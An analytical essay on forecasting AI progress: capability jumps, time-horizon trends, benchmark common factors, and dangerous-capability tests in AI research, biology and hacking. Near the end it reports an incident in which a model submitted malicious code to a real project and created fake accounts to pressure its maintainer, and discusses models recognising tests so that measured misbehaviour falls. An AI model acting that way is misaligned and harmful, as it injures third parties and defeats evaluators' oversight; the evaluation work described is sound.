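| Explosive power compared with the same weight of TNT | About 2 times | First nuclear weapons, 1945 | About 4,500 times |
| Fastest delivery of a weapon between continents | About 14 hours | First intercontinental missile, 1957 | About 24 minutes |

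About 32% of the trends contained at least one jump of this size. People had suggested many of the trends because they seemed to contain jumps, so this figure is too high for technology in general, and Grace treats it as an upper bound. Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked at 50 technologies and estimated that about four of them, or 8%, would contain a large, clear jump. He thought even this might be too high.

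The rate of progress changed sharply in fifteen of Grace's trends, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity, or sudden jump. She warns that she made this observation quickly. If it holds, a sudden gain is a reason to expect more fast progress rather than a pause while others catch up.

Some of these jumps were predictable too. A missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so anyone who had plotted rocket speeds could have foreseen the jump in delivery times, even though the delivery record itself showed only steadily improving bombers. The equivalent mistake in AI is to watch finished applications and ignore the abilities they depend on.

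Only two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a large jump. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a 2008 result four years ahead of trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that started the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of a short trend in labelling images. Chess programs and AlexNet are specialised systems, so they are poor guides to what a general-purpose system might do.

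### Are sudden abilities an illusion?

Language models seemed to supply better evidence for jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities were absent from smaller models but present in larger ones, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems even as the computing used to train them grew many times over, but the version with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) did much better.

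Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues answered in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often came from the scoring. In one large collection of tests, over 92% of the supposed emergent abilities they found appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a nearly right answer. When they scored the same arithmetic answers by how many digits were wrong, the improvement was smooth rather than sudden. They also made image-processing networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring method.

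If a task has *n* steps and one mistake ruins the result, a system that gets each step right with probability *p* completes the task with probability *pⁿ*.

| Accuracy per step (*p*) | 5-step task | 20-step task | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | Almost never |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A researcher who tests models only on the 100-step task sees almost no successes until accuracy per step is well above 95%. The success rate then climbs from under 1% to 90% while accuracy per step gains about five percentage points, without anything unusual happening inside the model.

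Schaeffer and colleagues' result helps forecasters, who can measure a model's success rate on each step, *p*, while its chance of getting every step right, *pⁿ*, is still close to zero. But a weapon that needs twenty steps to go right doesn't work any better because the first twelve did, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters for danger. The steep rise in the table is a misleading measure of how fast the model is improving, but it is relevant to when somebody could first use the model to do harm.

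### The length of task AI can finish

The most quoted chart of AI progress, introduced in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is also based on longer tasks. The researchers timed skilled people on software and research tasks that took from seconds to hours, and had AI agents attempt the same ones. They then fitted a curve relating each agent's success rate to how long people needed. An agent's time horizon is the human completion time at which its curve crosses 50%. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

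The formula above suggests why a horizon might grow exponentially. A system with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, which rises to 138 steps at 99.5% accuracy. Each time developers halve the error rate, that number of steps roughly doubles.

The doubling time has since shortened. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days over the long run, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. He had thought a jump to eight hours by August 2025 was plausible, but it didn't happen. There were no very large jumps, despite a big increase in the computing used for training.

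In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, describes forecasting in January 2026 that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model measured at that point managed about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out only two and a half months after its predecessor. The size of this apparent leap is uncertain because METR had few tasks long enough to measure it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model might have been barely better than the last one or more than ten times better.

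By June METR could not put an upper limit on what Claude Mythos 5 could do, even with 38 of its hardest software tasks, though it judged the model to be roughly on trend. The highest recent figure is an extrapolation from other test scores, cited by Naam (2026) in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. It puts the best horizon on 1 September 2026 at 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, a stricter standard than 50%. In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that such abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

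Ramez Naam criticises the 26.7-hour figure. Using data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI, he calculates that the horizon for real research work, at the same 80% reliability, was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Comparing each company's model with that model's own test scores still leaves a gap of 33 to 41 times. Real work is messier than a test that a computer can grade. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks staff give to AI may be impossible for anyone, which would make the true gap smaller. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a finding from METR's update that is consistent with his criticism. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

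Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a system that can do the shorter ones can soon do the longer ones too. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the time horizon by ten. A model that improved at a steady pace would appear to jump ahead in the first range and slow down in the second.

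The estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than the estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The chart is therefore decent evidence that progress has been fast and fairly regular, but poor evidence that any particular model can do a day's work unsupervised.

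### A smooth index and a steep test

Progress on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, also looks regular. The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to a data insight that Epoch AI published in September 2026. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, ahead of the trend and above the previous record of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Even if all five points were unexpected, the jump would be equal to about four months of earlier progress by AI Impacts' method, under which a ten-year discontinuity would require a jump of 140 points.

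One of the steepest rises on any single test happened during the same year. When ARC Prize, the foundation behind Chollet's puzzles, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its video games, which come without instructions, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, Mowshowitz had reported scores of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup in reviews of the new models. At 14 points a year, the index would have gained about nine points in those eight months.

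A broad index can easily hide a rise like that. Suppose an index is the average of twenty test scores. If the score on one test jumps from 1% to 79% and the others don't change, the average rises by less than four points. If the score on a different test jumps every month or two, the average climbs steadily, and a chart of it won't show that each ability arrived suddenly. Epoch AI's method is more complicated than an average, but it also combines many tests into one number. Grace's trends fit this pattern. Narrow features of products, such as the size of ships, had 4.6 discontinuities per trend, and all the other measures had 0.7.

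The danger might come from a narrow ability rather than from average ability. A regulator who watched only the index would see models improving at about the usual rate and miss that one of them had gone from hopeless to expert at finding flaws in power-grid software.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize ran it with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The software around the model added thirty points without any retraining. This is a small, harmless example of a missing component producing a sudden gain. It also means that a test on the day of release may understate what a model will do a month later.

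The March score gave no sign of the rise that followed, but earlier results in the series did. On the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% eighteen months later. Someone who expected the new version to follow the same pattern would have been right, though probably surprised by the speed.

None of this settles whether AI progress is really smooth. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that nobody has a scale that measures ability in equal units, as a thermometer measures temperature. Without one, the same history can look like a straight line, an exponential curve or a sudden jump, depending on what the researcher plots.

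### Mathematics in 2026

In mathematics, individual results show AI's progress better than any scale does. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high-school problems were still a challenge for AI in mid-2024. In 2025 general models reached gold-medal scores at the Olympiad. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture Paul Erdős had posed decades earlier, and that in July a mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Grossman's *Mathslopapocalypse* (2026) notes that within a day it had withdrawn three and revised fourteen. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

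djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The record for a single year had been four, so problems were falling at about sixteen times the best earlier rate.

Steady improvement can produce sudden results when success depends on passing a threshold. A proof fails if any step is wrong, so models that got steadily better at each step solved no famous problems for years and then solved dozens. The jump was also larger because mathematicians had collected hard problems for a century, and once models were good enough to solve some of them, a company could try hundreds at the same time. The rate may well drop when the problems that models can solve run out.

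The warning signs were ambiguous, which Yudkowsky would call smoke. Some time after the end of 2025, Epoch AI wrote that AI would probably soon solve problems no human had solved. Scientific American, in an article that called language models useful research assistants, said AI was "nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math". Both had seen much the same contest scores and the same early, patchy successes. People who read this evidence correctly had months to prepare, but a mathematician deciding whom to believe had no agreed way to choose.

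### Who would see it first

The clearest signs may also be out of public view. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at publicly released models could argue that progress jumped once, with the Claude Mythos models, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the chart also includes Anthropic's unreleased models.

Even specialists had expected a smaller speed-up at Anthropic than METR found. By Mowshowitz's account, METR's own team had not expected a substantial one, and Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, whereas METR's central estimate was about two times. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help rival developers. METR could publish its conclusions, but outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

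The prospecting company Earth AI announces its finds because it wants investors to hear about them, so the public quickly learns the details when AI helps find copper. A laboratory that discovered how to double the speed of AI research would have a strong commercial reason to say little about its method. The public record therefore contains a lot about the systems least likely to be dangerous, but has gaps where a sudden change would begin.

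## Whether abilities in different domains rise together

Outsiders often have to infer what a model can do from the few results its developer publishes. A company might report a new model's scores in maths and programming but not how well the model can attack a computer network. The published scores are good evidence of that ability if AI abilities tend to rise together, but very little evidence if each ability improves only when developers work on it.

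Several disagreements about specialised systems depend on whether abilities in different domains rise together. People who expect danger from general-purpose systems usually assume that a model that gets better at ordinary work also gets better at harmful work. People who count successes across domains need something to connect the domains, because otherwise successes with protein structures, weather and copper are unrelated.

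### What a common factor is

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that a single general intelligence lay behind the pattern. Researchers now look for the same pattern in AI models. Here are some invented scores, out of 100, for five general-purpose models:

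| Model | Maths | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 35 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 55 |
| C | 50 | 65 | 50 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 85 |
| E | 85 | 90 | 75 |

One developer made B and D and trained them on a lot of legal text. Another made A, C and E.

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) to 1 (they always rise together). Across these five models, the correlation is 0.91 between maths and law, 0.87 between maths and coding, and 0.61 between coding and law. If a sixth model scored 60 in maths, we could reasonably guess that it would score about 62 in coding and 64 in law.

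Researchers often use principal component analysis to summarise many tests. Once the tests are on the same scale, it finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. In this example, the sum gives the three tests nearly equal weight and captures 87% of the variation. Because all the weights are positive, a model with a high total tends to do well on every test, and the total is called a common factor. Almost all of the remaining 13% is a contrast between law and coding, which separates the two developers' models.

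The percentage depends on the number of tests as well as on how closely they are related. If every pair among *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, the common factor's share of the variation is

share = (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *k*

If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains 67% of the variance with three tests but only 52% with thirty. Even with three unrelated tests, it explains 33%. With few tests, the share can therefore be impressive even though the abilities are only loosely linked.

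### One factor or three

Early studies disagreed about how many factors explained the differences between language models' scores. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 models, many of them versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors fitted the scores best: comprehension (explaining 33% of the variation), predicting the next word (31%) and reasoning (17%). They concluded that the models' abilities "are not monolithic".

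The three factors were related but didn't always move in the same direction. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting the next word. But the sample was small for this kind of analysis, and the three-factor model fitted the data rather poorly, as Burnell, Hao and colleagues acknowledged.

A year later, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found a much stronger common factor. It compared 77 models from 21 families on eight well-known tests covering general knowledge, common sense, maths, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. One component captured nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the top three captured about 97%. Within each family, the main component rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in the computing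 used for training.

They also used the components, with results from models weaker than GPT-3.5, to predict fairly precisely how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. This is better evidence than the components explaining a large share of the variance, because the prediction could have failed. Programming ability contributed most to the prediction, so general ability alone did not account for it.

The choice of tests probably explains part of the disagreement. The *ADELE technical blog* cites the conflicting results as an example of what happens when researchers don't first assemble tests covering the full range of relevant abilities. Eight popular tests may overlap with each other more than a varied set of 27 tasks does.

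### Why the scores go together

Among schoolchildren aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet know more words because they tend to be older. The common factor in AI models' abilities might similarly reflect a separate cause that raises them all, rather than one ability improving another.

Model size could explain why scores on different tests rise together. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main factor in these studies is largely a stand-in for size. Release date could also explain it. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different tests. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. But Epoch AI warns that a wide spread of release dates pushes such figures up. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost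 any test, whether or not the abilities tested are related.

The correlation can help predict whether next year's models will be better at hacking as well as at maths, because that question is about change over time. But when two models were released in the same month, neither is newer, and the one that is better at maths may easily be worse at hacking, so the correlation doesn't help compare them.

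Some evidence suggests that the link between abilities in different domains has weakened. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 models on 14 tests. Among the 19 models with complete results on five of the tests, a single component captured 90% of the variation. In people, the figure is usually 40 to 60%. On four of the tests, the share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 80% for those released in the next six months, and to 64% for those released from September 2024, when developers began to release models that reason at length before answering. These models improved more at hard maths than at recalling facts.

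The fall would be important if it were real, but the last period contains only four models. With so few, even unrelated scores could produce a share of 64% by chance. Krakauer treats the result as provisional. He also notes that AI models are an unusual population for this kind of study. Developers train them on overlapping text and design each one to improve on the last, knowing which tests the public will judge it by, whereas people are not bred to do well on Spearman's tests.

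### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale on which Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, starts from the assumption that there is one common factor. It gives each model a capability and each test a difficulty, both on the same scale, and a slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects them:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

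A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes on either side of that point. Two tests, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

| Capability of the model | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
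| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Neither the models' capabilities nor the tests' difficulties are known beforehand, so Epoch AI estimates them together by finding the values that best reproduce the scores it has. It can compare an old model that took only an easy test with a new one that took only a hard test if a third model took both. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

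The paper that introduced the method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and test. It acknowledges that no single number can really capture a model's abilities. The approximation still worked well. The single number accounted for 71% of the variation on average on tests with more than 25 scores, and 81% on tests with more than 40.

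The errors differed by developer. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on one that involved images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. The developers seem to have focused on different abilities, as with the legal text in the invented example.

### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI later examined this leftover variation in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. It used tests created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, filled in missing scores from those of similar models, and ran a principal component analysis. The main component gave every test a positive weight and captured about half the variation. Part of the gap between this and Krakauer's 90% comes from the number of tests, since he used only five.

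Another component was of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents but poor at vision and very hard maths. The five highest scorers on it were all versions of Claude.

Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the common factor, and test scores would look much the same under either. The factor may be deep, meaning that one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. Or it may be contingent, meaning that the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers do all of that work at the same time because customers want models that can do everything.

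If the factor linking abilities across domains is deep, a company that only wants a model that is better at programming or legal work will also get one that is better at planning attacks. If the factor is contingent, dangerous abilities will arrive only when somebody pays to develop them or when they depend on skills that customers want.

Claudiness was slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and its models had not become exceptional at advanced maths as a result. Since then, Claude has helped Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean community certified the proof in November 2026. Anthropic may have worked separately on maths, or general improvement may have made Claude better at maths too. The unevenness was real, but within about a year it was no use for predicting what Claude would be unable to do.

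The general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to make a cybersecurity version, as *Domain-specific ECI* explains. A high score on the general index is therefore only indirect evidence that a model can break into a computer.

### Rising together from different levels

Two abilities can improve at the same speed while one remains far behind. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applied this measure to nine existing benchmarks. The best models' horizons for software, maths contests and science questions were 50 to 200 minutes or more, and were doubling every two to six months. Their horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter, but were growing at a similar rate.

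Computer use was improving about as fast as the other skills, so METR described it as roughly two years behind. A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings, which take a little under two years at four months each. One possible reason for the gap was a small problem, inaccurate mouse clicks, which the creators of one computer-use test had blamed for 75% of the failures they examined.

Self-driving also improved more slowly. METR estimated that the horizon for Tesla's system doubled about every 20 months. At that rate it would grow 2.3 times in two years, whereas a skill that doubled every four months would grow 64 times. Tesla's system is specialised, so its slower growth is also a hint that specialised systems don't automatically improve when general models do.

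METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slowing to less than exponential growth, which supports the idea that abilities rise together. But it used published scores and often had to estimate how long the tasks would take people. Researchers also tend to build tests for skills that AI is about to acquire. Management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States, were mostly missing from the tests. In a January 2026 note, METR still described the differences between domains as orders of magnitude.

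### Strong in one area, weak in the next

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, is a good example of a model with uneven abilities. The Decoder reported that it came close to the best Western models on popular benchmarks. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes then tested its hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on a test of writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a known flaw in software. Leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder.

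The institutes also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3's scores on popular tests would have led someone to greatly overestimate its hacking ability. But it would be wrong to dismiss that ability, because K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts.

AI abilities can rise unevenly even within one job. A hacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit for it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber tests that mostly measure writing exploits, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. It found no clear evidence of a similar jump in finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations rose sharply after the model's release, to more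 than three times the 2025 level by May, but spending on the search also rose sharply. When the maintainers of curl, widely used software that other AI tools had already scanned, tried the model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

This may reflect the tests as much as the model. Epoch AI knew of no test of finding flaws that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so a jump in this ability would have been difficult to see.

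The leading models are all weak at learning from experience. Epoch AI had models play a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly and saw little evidence that they learned from one game to the next (*The Epoch Brief*, July 2026). A common factor is calculated from the differences between models, so it can't reveal a weakness they all share.

### What happened when Moonshot removed the hacking material

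In October 2026 Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, an improved version of K3. It took the unusual precaution of removing material about cyberattacks from the training data, because it was going to let anyone download the model's weights and nobody can recall a model after that. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company did this amid growing fears that more autonomous AI would make hacking much easier.

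Moonshot had also trained a version without these cuts, which makes the case close to an experiment. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the hacking material | 90.5% |

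With the material removed, the released model failed twice as many tasks as the full version, but it kept most of the improvement over K3. The full version gained 57.2 percentage points and the released one 47.7, or 83% as much. Percentage points are harder to gain near the top of a test, so the scale used in Epoch AI's formula gives a fairer comparison. On that scale, the released model gained about 73% as much as the full version.

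The most likely explanation is that hacking draws on skills that Moonshot wanted the model to have. Someone who exploits a flaw has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does, write a program, and find out why the program failed. K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of AI coding agents, and a company can't easily remove such a model's hacking ability without weakening its programming. If that is right, developers of general-purpose models that program well should expect those models to be capable hackers, even if nobody set out to train them for hacking.

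This is one company's result on its own test, and other factors could explain at least part of it. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the model may have kept what K3 had learned from hacking material. The filter may also have missed a lot, because ordinary discussions of software bugs contain much of the same information. Only the comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro isolates the effect of the cuts. Many other things changed between K3 and K3.1 Pro, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from better programming in general.

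Hacking and programming are also closely related. The case gives little reason to think that a better programmer will know how to make a virus more infectious, because that depends on biological facts that don't appear in computer code. Removing dangerous material might work much better in biology, or it might not, if a model can work out the missing facts from ordinary textbooks, and one experiment in another domain can't settle which is true.

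### Why the correlations don't apply to an ore-finding model

Researchers found the common factor by comparing general-purpose models' scores on many tests. In each of these models, a single network learns maths, law and programming, so a larger network or a better training method can improve all three. When a mining company improves its prospecting model, however, it improves only prospecting.

A correlation describes a particular population and can be completely different in another. Suppose researchers tested a chess program, a protein model and an ore-finding model on all three specialities, and each scored 90 on its own test and 0 on the other two. The correlation between any two tests would be −0.5, so among these systems a high score on one test would be evidence of a low score on another.

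Epoch AI couldn't place an ore-finding model on its index, because the index requires at least four usable scores. It also warns in its FAQ that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own domain, so nobody can infer a high general score from an excellent prospecting result.

People are used to making this inference about each other. A geologist who finds a hidden ore body is probably also good at reading reports and doing arithmetic, because those abilities go together in people. The studies of language models give some support for reasoning about a chatbot in a similar way, with a wide margin for error. A program that can only score squares on a map has no other abilities to infer, but if a general-purpose agent had planned the search at Mingomba and written the software itself, its success would be some evidence about its other abilities.

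## What direct tests show that specialised systems cannot

Testers can have a model attack a copy of a real network and see how far it gets, rather than guess its hacking ability from its maths scores. Developers and outside testers now run many such tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations. They are better evidence than a specialised system's ore discovery because a model is unlikely to pass one without having much of the ability it tests.

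Suppose again that someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI systems capable of a catastrophe will exist within five years. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the best current model has a 0.50 probability of passing a realistic test of attacking a power grid if such systems are near, and 0.05 if they are not. A pass would have a likelihood ratio of 10 and would raise the estimate to about 71%. A failure would lower it to about 12%, while an ore discovery would barely change it from 20%.

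### AI research

A system that could do AI research well might speed up the arrival of every other dangerous ability. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of that work, choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The model under test could not write or run experiment code, so it described each experiment in words to a second AI agent, which did the programming and reported the results. Every model and human expert used the same programming agent, so better programming skills gave none of them an advantage.

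There were eight tasks, such as choosing training data and making a model resist malicious requests. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. A model that needed only 20 hours to match the best expert's 40-hour score counted as twice as efficient.

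Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and about every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, doubled only every 14.6 months and did not accelerate.

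Being 2.3 times as efficient with experiments speeds up research by a smaller factor, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. If experiments took up half the time on a project, the project would finish about 1.4 times as fast.

The tasks were also tidier than real research, because each gave the model a fast, reliable score of its progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts', although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts could see the scoring when they did the tasks, so the second comparison is unfair to the model.

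Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas. Among 540 solutions that models had submitted, they found none with a component that wasn't already in the literature. This doesn't show a human advantage, because the experts hadn't invented anything either. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 20% of the experts' solutions as using a known recipe, 72% as combining known methods, and 8% as modifying a known method.

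The test gave every participant a problem, so it couldn't measure who is better at finding one worth solving. Other tests suggest models are weaker at this. In TASTE, which Anthropic published in August 2026, models chose between two safety research proposals 92 times. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with what human researchers in the same fields went on to do, and found that the AI agents fell well short of the human communities. But both tests measure agreement with people, so a model with better ideas than the researchers would also score poorly.

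### Biology

OpenAI gave SecureBio, an organisation that assesses the biological risks of AI, access to GPT-6.2 Astra about three weeks before its public release on 17 November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored about 61% on a difficult virology test, against 21.6% for human experts. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had scored only about three percentage points lower, so most of the lead over experts was not new. The new model did modestly better than GPT-6 Astra on another test of biological knowledge and worse on two more.

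Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. Anthropic ran a trial closer to real use, in which teams worked with Claude Mythos 5.2 on demanding biology projects. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card, Anthropic's published report on the model's abilities and risks. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no team's report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new an idea was.

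Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the second of its biology thresholds. Mowshowitz agrees, but he wants to know what score would have changed the company's decision. If a developer doesn't set that score in advance, it can always decide that its latest model falls just short, and outsiders then learn more from the scores than from the decision.

OpenAI has tried to stop models from passing tests by remembering published answers. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test built on 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. The model reads about each experiment and estimates the probability that the result will support a given hypothesis. In another test, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and plan how to check the result. The laboratory was simulated, so the test left out the practical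 problems that cause many beginners to fail.

### Hacking

OpenAI thinks its models have already reached Critical in cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels (High and Critical) that its rules set for dangerous abilities. OpenAI defines a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

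In July 2026 OpenAI rated its GPT-5.6 models High. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical. GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper counterpart, Sol, followed in November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

California's law counts a major cyberattack that a model carries out by itself as a catastrophe. If OpenAI's rating is right, AI already largely has one dangerous ability, and the remaining questions are who can use it and how well the safeguards work. OpenAI was judging its own product, and it had reasons to rate it too high or too low, because a Critical rating advertises a powerful model but also commits the company to expensive protections.

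Anthropic handles the same problem by offering one model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable, the version for everyone, has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. A member of the public who asks Fable for help with an attack and is refused learns about the safeguards but almost nothing about what the model can do.

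### Conduct

Loss of control also depends on whether a system will use its abilities against people's intentions. The clearest recent evidence comes from a test that went wrong in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and without the model's usual cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted.

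The institute then replayed the scenario (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026). The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. A test that only asked models about attacking strangers would therefore have given a reassuring result.

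Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment that month. In September it had already raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by its models' own behaviour from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

The incident shows that a model able to recognise harm may still cause it. An ore-finding model could never produce evidence like this. But this is one case, with the safeguards off, and it doesn't show how often a model would do such a thing in ordinary use.

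### What the tests miss

Newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute ran the scenario with them, but they also said more often that they were in a test. The drop in attacks could therefore reflect either better behaviour or a better ability to recognise tests.

A model can appear to become safer simply by getting better at recognising tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it believes are real and 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of all tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 5.5% of runs. If a later version recognises 90% of them, they will see it in 1.9%. The measured rate would have fallen by almost two thirds with no change in how the model behaves in the real world.

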